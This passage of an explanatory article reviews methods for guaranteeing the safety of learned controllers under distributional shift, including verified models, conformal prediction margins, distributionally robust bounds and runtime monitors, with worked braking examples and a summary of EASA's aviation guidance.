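The guarantee fails if every model is wrong, for example on ice that allows only 1 m/s². It can also fail if the road changes, because after a dry stretch the program has already discarded the model it needs for the next wet patch. In one simulation, a car had to cross a junction and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models between the two tasks, which works when the designer knows where conditions may change.

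They also tested the method on adaptive cruise control, with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and changed at random between runs. The controller had no safety violations in 1,000 training runs. Their earlier method, Justified Speculative Control, had 204 more crashes and earned less reward. But the new method had an important advantage because its models included the right kind of error. The researchers translated the safety checks into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover mistakes in the translation. They point to a verified compiler that would remove this step.

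### Guarantees from samples

For many machines, nobody has even one model accurate enough to start from. Samari and colleagues review a few hundred articles on proving properties from recorded data. Some methods first fit a model to the data, but the difference between that model and the machine is hard to quantify. Others work directly from the data. Both kinds of proof need an assumption that connects the recorded situations to the unrecorded ones.

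Suppose an engineer wants to show that a car's deceleration under full braking is at least 7.5 m/s² at every speed up to 20 m/s. She measures it at each whole-number speed from 0 to 20 m/s, and the lowest value is 7.7 m/s². She assumes that the deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each m/s of speed, a limit known as a Lipschitz constant. No speed is more than 0.5 m/s from a measured one, so the deceleration is at least 7.6 m/s² at every speed in this range.

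This conclusion is certain if the constant is right, but the measurements cannot confirm the constant because they would miss a narrow dip between two test speeds. The number of measurements also grows quickly with the number of variables. Testing every combination of 21 values for each of four variables takes 194,481 measurements.

Known structure can replace much of this data. If the stopping distance never gets shorter as speed increases, a single stop from 20 m/s within 26 m shows that the car also stops within 26 m from every lower speed. This inference depends on the pattern holding without exception.

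The engineer can get a statistical guarantee without this knowledge of the physics by testing speeds drawn at random and applying the 3/N rule. As before, the guarantee holds only for speeds drawn in the same way.

All these guarantees apply only to the machine and the road that produced the data. If the engineer made every measurement in dry weather, the guarantees don't cover rain.

### Error bounds from past runs

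Conformal prediction, which UNISafe used to set its alarm threshold, uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a learned model predicts a car's deceleration, and an engineer records the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs. The 90th smallest of these errors is 0.3 m/s². If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is at most 0.3 m/s² is at least 90%.

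For n runs and a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The errors can follow any distribution, and the model can be poor, though a poor model makes the threshold large. A controller can use the threshold as a safety margin, for example by planning for 0.3 m/s² less braking than the model predicts.

Adding the margin changes the controller, which then visits different states and takes different actions. Its errors therefore no longer come from the distribution used to set the threshold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe.

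The state is a single number x that starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The model predicts that x rises at the rate u, where u is the action, but x actually falls at the rate (1 + x) · u, so the model's direction is wrong. The recordings come from a controller that always chooses u = −0.3. This makes x rise, so every recorded run is safe.

In 90% of those runs, the largest model error is at most 1.34. The designer uses 1.34 as the margin in a barrier filter, which adjusts actions so that x stays above zero according to the model. At the start of a run, the filter raises u to between 0.84 and 1.34, which makes x fall below zero in every run. With the filter on, the model's error is at least 2.5 from the start, almost twice the margin. Few models are this wrong, but the example shows that a margin meant to make a controller safer can cause the failure.

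### Budgeting for a policy update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by limiting how much each update can increase the error:

1. Run the current controller, which has a margin r, and record the largest model error in each run.
2. Take a high-ranking error q from the sorted list.
3. Choose the smallest new margin r′ for which r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|. The constant κ is the most that a run's largest error can grow for each unit of change in the margin.
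4. Build the next controller with the margin r′ and repeat.

Suppose r = 2, q = 1.35 and κ = 0.3. The new margin is 1.35 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A designer who ignored the effect of the update would reduce the margin to 1.35, leaving no room for new errors.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles. Near the obstacles, the robot moved in a somewhat different direction from the one the controller commanded. They updated the controller over 20 rounds, using 200 runs to set each margin and 500 to evaluate it. They aimed to keep at least 90% of runs within the error bound.

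| Method | Runs within the error bound | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the margin once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Reset the margin each round, without a budget | 87.2% | 100% |
| Reset the margin with a budget for shift | 99.8% | 100% |

The budget kept the error bound valid where the simpler methods did not. But no method caused a collision, so this experiment does not show that the budget made the robot safer. On a second task, balancing a pendulum, setting the margin once also worked well.

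In the maze experiment, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the next controller's runs will be safe. That is far too weak if a failure means a fatal crash. The formula for q requires about 150 runs per round for this guarantee, and about 1.5 million to raise the 90% to 99.9%. The 95% confidence also applies to each round separately. For the 90% guarantee to hold in all 20 rounds with 95% confidence, the designer would need more than 300 runs per round.

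The constant κ is another weak point. It depends on how sharply the real dynamics can change, which the designer does not know exactly, and its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of a run. The researchers suggest estimating κ from data, though this lowers confidence somewhat. Their method also allows the first controller to be unsafe, so the early runs may need to take place in a simulator or be protected in some other way.

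The budget covers only shift that the policy itself causes. If the designer collects the runs on dry roads and it then rains, the new errors come from a change in the world, which κ does not limit.

### Allowing for a limited change in the world

A distributionally robust controller prepares for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If that distance is at most ρ, then

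expected cost in use ≤ expected cost in training + L · ρ

where L is the most that the cost can change for each unit of change in the disturbances. With a training cost of 2, L = 5 and ρ = 0.08, the expected cost in use is at most 2.4. The full bound has a further term for the limited amount of training data. That term shrinks as data accumulate, but L · ρ does not. The designer can reduce it only by finding a controller that is less sensitive to disturbances.

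The paper tests this on a simulated system with two state variables over ten steps. An ordinary bound, which assumed no shift, was too low at every dataset size. The robust bound held, and the robust controller also had a lower cost. However, the researchers chose a shift within the radius ρ = 0.08. On a real machine, the designer has to choose ρ before knowing how much conditions will change.

The bound also applies to an average, so a single run could be a disaster while the average stays within the bound. For example, a radius of 0.08 allows one run in 100 to have disturbances 8 units away from those in training, although the disturbances in the experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.02. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known, so it covers unusual gusts of wind but not a road that halves the braking.

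*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) handles uncertain dynamics with adaptive control, in which an extra feedback loop counteracts the difference between the model and the machine. The loop keeps the distributional shift small, so the designer doesn't have to assume that it is. The method guarantees a maximum Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of states at every moment. A planner can then keep all the distributions within that distance clear of obstacles.

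Engineers have flown earlier controllers of this family on a small-scale NASA airliner model, a Learjet and drones. But feedback can counteract an error only while the actuators have force to spare. On the wet road, the example car is already braking as hard as it can, so adaptation cannot raise its deceleration from 4 m/s² to 7.5 m/s².

### Monitor and recover

Many safety systems respond to shift by detecting unfamiliar inputs and preventing the network from making a decision. Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that this "detect and abstain" approach is often impractical. Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, as the cart-pole experiment by Lin and colleagues showed, and false alarms can cause harm. For example, hospital staff stop responding to medical monitors that raise too many false alarms, which endangers patients. Abstaining is also a poor option for a machine that must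 keep moving and has nobody to take over.

One proposed alternative is to monitor safety directly. In one example, a network predicts the next states of a simulated vehicle, and a program calculates how far those states are from breaking a safety limit. The program uses adaptive conformal prediction to put an error range around that distance, and raises an alarm if the range includes a violation. The network also keeps training on new data, which reduces false alarms. In tests with fixed and moving obstacles, the monitor caught most violations in time, even under distributional shift.

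Lin and Lee say the error range has a probabilistic guarantee under any shift, whereas Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that adaptive conformal prediction generally fails to give such guarantees for control. These statements are compatible because the adaptive method controls the long-run share of misses but doesn't limit the chance of a miss at a particular moment. It widens its range after a miss and narrows it after a success, so the share of misses approaches the target over time. That may be enough for a weather forecast, but a car's first miss may destroy it.

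The monitor also needs evidence of the danger while there is still time to act. On the wet road, a monitor that measures only the gap and the speed doesn't get that evidence until the car brakes, which is too late.

The "recover" part of the proposal changes the input so that the network can keep working. In Lin and Lee's example, a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make new images resemble the training data. These corrections partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers affected by bad weather or image faults, without retraining them. The method could help a car with a dirty lens, but not one on a wet road, where the input already resembles the training data.

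### Is proof necessary?

The case for requiring proof is strongest when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Fulton and Platzer start from the view that testing alone cannot guarantee the safety of a self-driving car. They compare safe learning to unverified software, and verifiably safe learning to verified software. The sample sizes above support their view, since a method that needs 1.5 million runs to establish 99.9% safety is of little use when the target is one failure in a billion.

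But a proof does not entirely remove the need for these statistics. If one road in 1,000 provides less than 7.5 m/s² of braking, the proof for the example car supports a crash rate of at most one in 1,000 on a randomly chosen road. To support a rate of one in a billion, somebody would have to show that at most one road in a billion provides so little braking.

The proof can replace a hard question with an easier one. An instrumented car can measure a road's grip thousands of times a day without risking a collision, and a monitor can keep checking it in use. There is no similarly easy way to check the assumption that a camera network recognises every lorry.

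A middle position is to use proof as one part of a safety argument. A test guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) includes "Formal Methods for Augmentation" among the approaches it emphasises for AI-enabled systems. It warns that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from particular tests. For the example car, a designer might prove that a shield works with accurate distance readings, estimate the sensor's errors from data, and keep the car off icy roads. If the sensor exceeds its error bound on one trip in 10,000 and the grip is too low on one in 1,000, the argument supports a crash rate of at most the sum of these risks, or 1.1 in 1,000 trips.

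Other researchers consider statistical or adaptive guarantees a better basis for learned controllers. Gahlawat and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst case within fixed bounds makes controllers overly cautious, and that probabilistic guarantees suit systems trained on data. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that falling back to a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

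Not every safety claim needs a proof, as Waymo's injury record shows. But tests and statistical guarantees have premises too, because they assume that future runs will resemble past ones or differ by a limited amount. Distributional shift can violate that assumption as easily as the premise about brakes.

### What European aviation regulators ask for

EASA's current documents are closest to the middle position. Its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific asks for evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. A developer must show that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which it is intended. The evidence covers:

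- how the developer chose, labelled and checked the data
- verification, validation and tests of robustness, including abnormal and edge-case conditions
- how well the model generalises beyond its training data
- how the operator will detect data drift and declining performance after the system enters service.

The paper does not call for a mathematical proof. It warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and raises the question of whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal situations. It suggests that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may need no separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The reasoning behind a shield is similar, because the shield checks each action instead of the network that proposed it.

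EASA is still developing the detailed rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends its framework to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on the draft until August 12.

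The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes EASA's framework as having four parts: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process, explainability, and mitigation of the safety risk that remains after the other three. EASA says in its machine learning guidance that research is still needed to find efficient and practicable ways to meet some of its objectives.
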